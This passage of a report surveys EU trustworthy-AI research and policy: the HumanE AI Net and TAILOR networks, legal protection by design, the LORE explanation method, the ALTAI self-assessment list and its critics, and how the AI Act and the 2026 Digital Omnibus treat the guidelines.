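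TAILOR's Handbook covers the same methods. Its entry *Fair Machine Learning* describes cleaning the training data as the most flexible approach and the easiest to inspect. Thilakarathne and Aler Tubella added that somebody should also look at which applicants gain and which lose before choosing a method.

The network's best-known results are practical tools. In CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, the network's coordinator, Paul Lukowicz, described a micro-project to help surgeons remove pancreatic tumours. The researchers built a system that displays images of the tumour and surrounding tissue in augmented reality glasses during the operation. Lukowicz, who wants AI to be a kind of "cognitive exoskeleton", called the operation "effectively a collaboration between AI and the surgeon". The tool supports human agency because the surgeon still does the cutting, but it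 supports human oversight only if the surgeon can tell when the image in the glasses is wrong.

Some work by the same researchers does not belong to the network. *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, a paper from Umeå, translates ethical principles into concrete requirements, as one would expect of Dignum's work package, but its acknowledgements credit a Swedish foundation and not HumanE AI Net.

### Legal protection by design

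The fifth work package also included lawyers, whose main idea was "legal protection by design". Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who had contributed to the debate on law and computing well before the network began, coined the term. In *Legal Protection by Design*, she defines it as building into technology the protection that fundamental rights and the rule of law provide.

The 2019 plan distinguishes two levels. At the first, developers turn specific legal rules into technical specifications. For example, EU data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, so if agreeing takes one click, withdrawing should too. The second level concerns the checks and balances behind such rules. For example, a rejected loan applicant should be able to find out that a program made the decision, learn the logic behind it and contest it.

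Hildebrandt's approach differs from software that simply enforces the law. If a car physically cannot exceed the speed limit, its driver cannot speed to get a dying man to hospital and defend that choice afterwards. Hildebrandt's approach would preserve both possibilities. It also differs from ethics by design, because legislators and courts decide which norms matter, rather than developers following their own consciences. The plan adds the economic argument that enforceable law stops unscrupulous companies from pushing ethical ones out of the market.

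Of the seven requirements, accountability is the closest to legal protection by design, which covers the redress for individuals that TAILOR's research programme had largely replaced with reproducibility. Legal protection by design also addresses the "lawful" component of trustworthy AI, to which the guidelines add little. In *From Ethics to Effective Legal Protection*, Moraes later compared it with ethics by design under the EU's AI Act and concluded that ethics by design is not enforceable and offers no way to balance competing claims and reach a final decision. This is a fair criticism of voluntary principles. But a designer who follows only the law has no guidance where the law sets no rule, for example on a legal but slightly addictive app, and this was one reason to write ethics guidelines.

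The network planned a report with a coherent set of design principles based on European law. Its lawyers also taught developers. TU Wien lists a tutorial on data protection law in 2020 and another on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in 2021.

### LORE and the question of credit

The network's page on AI4Europe includes LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), a method for explaining a single decision by an opaque model. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presented the method more than two years before the network started, and CORDIS also lists it among the results of XAI, a separate EU-funded project. LORE nevertheless shows how much the two networks had in common.

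Suppose a bank's model rejects a 22-year-old who has no job and no car and wants to borrow 10,000 euros. LORE needs only to submit applications to the model and receive its answers, without looking inside it.

1. The program invents applicants who resemble her. It uses a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines their characteristics over ten rounds and keeps the candidates that score best. A candidate scores well for being close to her and for getting the desired answer from the bank's model. For half of the candidates that answer is "deny", and for the other half it is "grant".
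2. From these invented applicants and the model's answers, the program trains a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions.
3. It follows her path through the tree and reads off a rule: the model denies a loan if age ≤ 25, job = none and amount > 5,000.
4. It searches the tree for rules that lead to "grant" and keeps those with the fewest conditions that she fails to meet. Here there are two: be over 25 and ask for at most 5,000, or have a job as a clerk and own a car. She fails two conditions in each.

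The method works because a model that is complicated overall may be simple among applicants similar to the one being explained. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to invent these applicants because random ones might nearly all get the same answer, and the tree then could not show where the decision changes from "deny" to "grant". In experiments, Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE imitated the opaque models more accurately than existing methods did.

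However, the rules describe the tree, not the bank's model, so they are only as accurate as the tree's imitation of the model. The method also assumes that someone can query the model as often as necessary, which a court or the bank could do but a customer could not. Some of the advice is useless because it would require the applicant to be older.

Another of the paper's examples involves predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The rule for "high risk" includes being African-American, and one change that would reverse the label is being Native American. The defendant cannot act on this, but it gives a lawyer grounds to investigate the system for discrimination.

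According to LORE's entry in the platform's catalogue, AI4Europe's *LORE* (2021), the method addresses the "explicability" requirement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR's phrase is "meaningful information about the logic involved". "Explicability" is one of the expert group's four ethical principles, so whoever wrote the entry seems to have mistaken a voluntary principle for a legal duty.

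### People or properties?

In their aims, TAILOR broadly treated the requirements as properties of a system that someone can check, while HumanE AI Net started from human autonomy. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted researchers to judge the quality of the final decision a person makes with a tool's help, not only the accuracy of the tool. After 18 months, HumanE AI Net had extended its definition of trustworthiness to systems that people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting", and contrasted these with systems that "only" meet technical specifications.

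That definition has a weakness, because people can mistakenly feel that they understand a system. A friendly chatbot with a plausible explanation for everything would score well under it. The expert group wanted AI to deserve trust, not merely receive it. To tell the difference, researchers need the kind of measurement that TAILOR worked on, such as whether an explanation matches what the model does.

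Some of HumanE AI Net's researchers approached the problem by studying the people who use AI systems. fortiss lists a 2024 study among its publications from the project that used EEG recordings of brain activity to measure how mental workload and explanations affect "appropriate AI reliance", meaning that people accept a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. A supervisor who is too tired or too impressed to reject bad advice provides no oversight, whatever their formal role. The Roadmap contains no research question of this kind.

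The networks were more alike in their methods. HumanE AI's plan also calls for auditing, formal verification and ways to measure how far a system complies with legal and ethical principles. Its first research chapter recommends combining neural networks with logic, which was TAILOR's central thesis. Two of LORE's developers, Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti, contributed to the plan, and a third, Salvatore Ruggieri, wrote TAILOR's Handbook chapter on fairness.

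HumanE AI Net's interest in people did not always protect their autonomy either. In the plan, a main reason for keeping a human in the loop is that human knowledge makes learning more efficient and its results more robust. This kind of collaboration need not include the power to stop the system. The contributors wrote that users must keep final control, but they also wanted machines to read attention, emotion and attitude from micro-expressions, heart rate and other signals that people give off unconsciously. A system with these abilities could be a considerate assistant, but it would also be well equipped to manipulate its user, which the guidelines' first requirement is supposed to prevent. The plan has a research goal on detecting manipulation, but it concerns the quality of public information, not the assistant itself.

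### Work across the networks

AI4Europe (2020) gave TAILOR and HumanE AI Net as examples of how the ICT-48 programme promoted European ethical values. AI4Media, ELISE and VISION made general commitments to trustworthy AI, but these commitments do not show whether the networks used the seven requirements or ALTAI in their own work.

The joint workshops and research agenda gave the networks a chance to combine their approaches. In 2022, HumanE AI Net and the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre started an annual conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence. The organisers intended it to continue after the project ended, and scheduled the fourth edition for June 2025 in Pisa.

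## The assessment list in use and in law, 2019 to 2026

While the networks did research based on the seven requirements, the expert group turned the requirements into ALTAI, a list of questions that a developer could answer. ALTAI was therefore the most direct way to put the guidelines into practice, and developers could use it without a research network.

### From draft to final list

Theodorou counted 131 questions in the draft list of April 2019, in *Towards AI Governance*, a set of slides from Umeå University. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot between June and December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). They could comment through an online survey, the AI Alliance (the Commission's discussion forum on AI) or, for a selected few, long interviews known as "deep dives".

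Researchers from AI4EU, the project behind the EU's shared AI platform, held the interviews between late September and early November 2019. They approached up to 50 organisations and spoke to an average of 3.6 people in each interview, among them chief executives, lawyers and data analysts. Two members of the expert group, Virginia Dignum and Raja Chatila, coordinated the work, so the group was partly collecting opinions on its own text. The organisations had also volunteered, so they were probably more favourable to the guidelines than most.

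The interviewees complained that the list was too long, too abstract and repetitive, and that many of its questions applied to any software. It also mixed questions for a whole company with questions about a single project. Small firms said they lacked the tools to assess their systems, and large ones said they lacked trained people. Every organisation interpreted the principles differently. But Theodorou reports that the interviewees found the list comprehensive and useful, and that answering its questions had made them think about responsible AI. They generally preferred soft regulation, although fines or certification might have given them a stronger reason to use the list.

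The High-Level Expert Group on AI published a shorter final version in July 2020. According to *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the home page of the web tool, the group removed overlaps, simplified the wording, let users skip questions that did not apply to them and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It did not adopt two other suggestions from the interviewees, to organise the questions by risk and to allow for how mature a system is. Both points came up again in later reviews.

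### How a user works through it

The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that an organisation begin with a fundamental rights impact assessment, which includes checking whether the system could discriminate, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020). A mixed team then answers the questions. The group's *How to complete ALTAI* suggests including developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system.

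The web tool has one section for each requirement and three kinds of question. Questions on a white background are about the system's features. Answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations, and in red questions the team rates its own compliance.

Suppose a bank has built a chatbot for people who want a loan. One question under transparency is whether the bank tells users that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that TAILOR's Roadmap had left out. If the bank's team answers no, the natural recommendation is to tell them, for instance in the chatbot's first message. At the end of the section, the team rates the bank's transparency. After finishing all seven sections, it receives its recommendations and a spider diagram that scores each requirement from 0 to 5. Only the bank can see the results, and nobody checks whether its answers are true or whether it follows the advice.

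### The web tool and the networks

Barry O'Sullivan, the expert group's vice-chair, built the tool with his team at the Insight Centre in Cork. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *ALTAI Assessment Tool* (2021) presented it as a prototype, and AI4Europe's *Ethic Assessment Tools* links to it from the same EU platform. This is the clearest case of a member putting the group's work into practice. However, the tool does not seem to have been ICT-48 work, since its website lists Science Foundation Ireland as its funder.

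There is no known public record of any ICT-48 network assessing its own systems with ALTAI. TAILOR's Handbook describes ALTAI as one of the most famous self-assessment tools and counts 19 questions on human agency and oversight, but does not report anyone in the network answering them. *Ethical Observatory Report* (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021) mentions contacts between AI4EU and three of the networks, but these are not evidence of an assessment. An annex to the report covers ethics training for an "AI4Media pilot", which was probably one of AI4EU's own pilots rather than the network of the same name.

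ALTAI results are confidential, so a network could have used the tool without telling anyone. The networks mostly produced methods and papers, whereas ALTAI is for systems that somebody intends to use. But some of their prototypes would have suited it well, such as HumanE AI Net's augmented reality glasses for surgeons.

In a 2022 proposal, APICe's *Grounding Trustworthy AI*, TAILOR researchers tried to go beyond a questionnaire by translating the requirements into measurable performance indicators. They planned metrics and tools for measuring and repairing existing systems, a controlled environment for testing them, and methods for designing new ones. These are the same three tasks as in the Roadmap. They wrote that nobody had yet developed robust ways to measure whether a system complies. ALTAI was two years old by then, so they evidently did not regard it as a measurement.

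The project received funding from TAILOR and from StairwAI, which helped companies with little technical knowledge use the EU's AI platform. Both had ended by August 2024, and no set of indicators from the proposal is known to have been published.

### What a score is worth

Many others tried the list. ETAPAS, an EU project on ethical technology in public administration, found 26 papers on its use in fields from education to the military. The usual complaint is that organisations assess themselves. EU projects that had used ALTAI told ETAPAS that respondents skipped many questions and tended to answer defensively, and that outside reviewers should cross-check the results.

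The expert group's defence is that it never offered a certificate. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* describes its questions as "aimed at encouraging thoughtful reflection", and the tool's website disclaims any guarantee that an assessed system meets the requirements. This is a good but limited defence. A team that wants to find its own weak spots has little reason to lie in a confidential questionnaire.

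But people may treat the result as a certificate. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023), the most thorough review of ALTAI, praises it for moving the debate from principles to procedures. The paper also lists as an advantage that a company with a high score could say after a failure that it had done everything one could reasonably expect.

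The reply is a weaker defence of the scoring. According to Radclyffe and colleagues, users cannot see how much each answer counts, and the tool does not adjust for risk, even though software that flies an aeroplane needs far more governance than software that allocates its seats. Failing the fundamental rights assessment does not lower the score. If the tool is meant for reflection, it is unclear why a team needs a score, and one with unknown weights may lead the team to focus on the wrong issues.

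*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a trial at the appliance maker Whirlpool. The researchers used ALTAI to assess a voice assistant for factory workers. The system scored lower on human agency and societal well-being than on the other five requirements, yet the tool gave no recommendations for those two. The researchers suspected that some questions had lowered the scores because they did not apply or offered no accurate answer.

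In their workshops, however, users raised a real problem of human agency. New operators might learn to follow the assistant's suggestions so passively that they never became experts, leaving the factory with nobody who could do the work without it. The low score may therefore have been right, but the reason emerged only when users discussed it.

ETAPAS offers a weighted alternative, in which a team first decides which risks matter most for its system. It relies more on factual questions ("did you do this?") than on self-ratings. Its comparison with ALTAI favours its own method, but reports that ALTAI is quicker and that ETAPAS users often need help.

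ALTAI also has no pass mark. *Ethical AI Governance (2024)*, a review of evaluation methods, found that even similar industries using similar methods measured different things, and called for benchmarks and acceptable thresholds for each use. The expert group's reply is strongest on this point, because a single threshold for chatbots and flight controls would make little sense. A version of the list for each field would help. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) recommended this in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, after trying the list on a driver-assistance system with a fictitious company as its developer. They found the list largely applicable, but also wanted separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system.

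The spider diagram's failure to show conflicts between requirements is harder to excuse. When privacy gets in the way of checking for discrimination, for instance, the diagram shows two scores and no connection between them. No formula can settle such a conflict, so reflection is the right response, but the team first has to notice the conflict. The people interviewed in 2019 had asked for examples of trade-offs for this reason.

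### Two later alternatives

AIOLIA, another EU project, started from the systems. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) describes six use cases that paired academics with companies and other users of AI. Together they produced 12 principles, divided into 37 components, and 175 practical measures. Five of the principles closely match requirements in ALTAI. This gives some support to the expert group's choice, but the researchers knew ALTAI well, so the match is not independent evidence.

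Four of the 12 principles (human oversight, user autonomy, avoiding over-reliance and loss of skills, and freedom of expression) fall under human agency and oversight, the requirement that has no heading in TAILOR's Roadmap. None of the 12 is about the environment, TAILOR's main focus under the sixth requirement. At least in this case, people who work with AI systems apparently worried about different things than people who do research on them.

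Bayerl and colleagues also found that the categories overlapped. Auditability, for example, came up under robustness, avoiding harm and accountability. In a medical case, many people in different roles shared the responsibilities. Participants saw a tension between the demand for traceability and the risk that accountability would either be spread so widely that nobody was clearly responsible or fall on individual doctors who had not designed the system. A questionnaire with seven separate sections is poorly suited to such problems.

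Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, went in the opposite direction and tried to replace some of the judgement with an algorithm. They draw a system as a network of nodes. Some nodes are aspects of ALTAI's requirements, such as accuracy, and others are components of the system. An arrow from one node to another means that the first relies on the second. Two algorithms developed for ranking web pages then give every node a score:

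- PageRank typically passes 85% of each node's score along its arrows, in equal shares, and spreads the other 15% evenly over all the nodes. It repeats this until the scores settle. A node scores well if important nodes rely on it.
- TrustRank works in the same way, except that the 15% goes only to nodes that a person has marked as trusted.

A component with a high PageRank and a low TrustRank is important but poorly connected to anything trusted, so developers should monitor it.

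The method can help developers see where to look, but it does not remove the subjectivity. In one invented example with 17 nodes, the TrustRank of the most central component ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, depending on which nodes the researchers chose to trust. The scores depend only on the arrows in the diagram and the choice of trusted nodes, so a component that fails every day would score the same as one that never fails, unless somebody changed the diagram. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the trusted nodes is subjective and that they lacked detailed data on real systems.

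### The guidelines in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 set binding rules on some of the subjects the guidelines cover, but it did not make the guidelines themselves binding. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) notes that the guidelines are among the documents the Act's rules should take into account. The Act names them in three of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty, so no authority can fine a company for ignoring one.

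Recital 7 says the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles and encourages their use in design, standards and codes of conduct. Recital 165 encourages companies to apply elements of the guidelines voluntarily to any AI system, high-risk or not. Article 95, the matching provision, obliges the authorities to facilitate codes of conduct, but companies can decline to sign them.

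Human oversight is the first requirement in the guidelines, which are advisory. Article 14 of the AI Act makes it a legal duty for high-risk systems, with the aim of averting harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, or at least limiting it. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system where feasible, specify measures for the user to take, or both. Other articles cover data governance, transparency and robustness. The Act leaves environmental impact mostly to voluntary codes.

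Article 14 of the AI Act is binding, but critics cited in TAILOR's Handbook complain that it gives little detail on what human overseers are responsible for, and that overseers could use this to shift blame to the designers. The Act also requires public bodies, and banks that score people's creditworthiness, to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, a step that was optional for ALTAI's users.

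These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A bank that builds a model to judge loan applicants must already obey data protection law, but the human oversight requirements in Article 14 will not bind it until December 2027.
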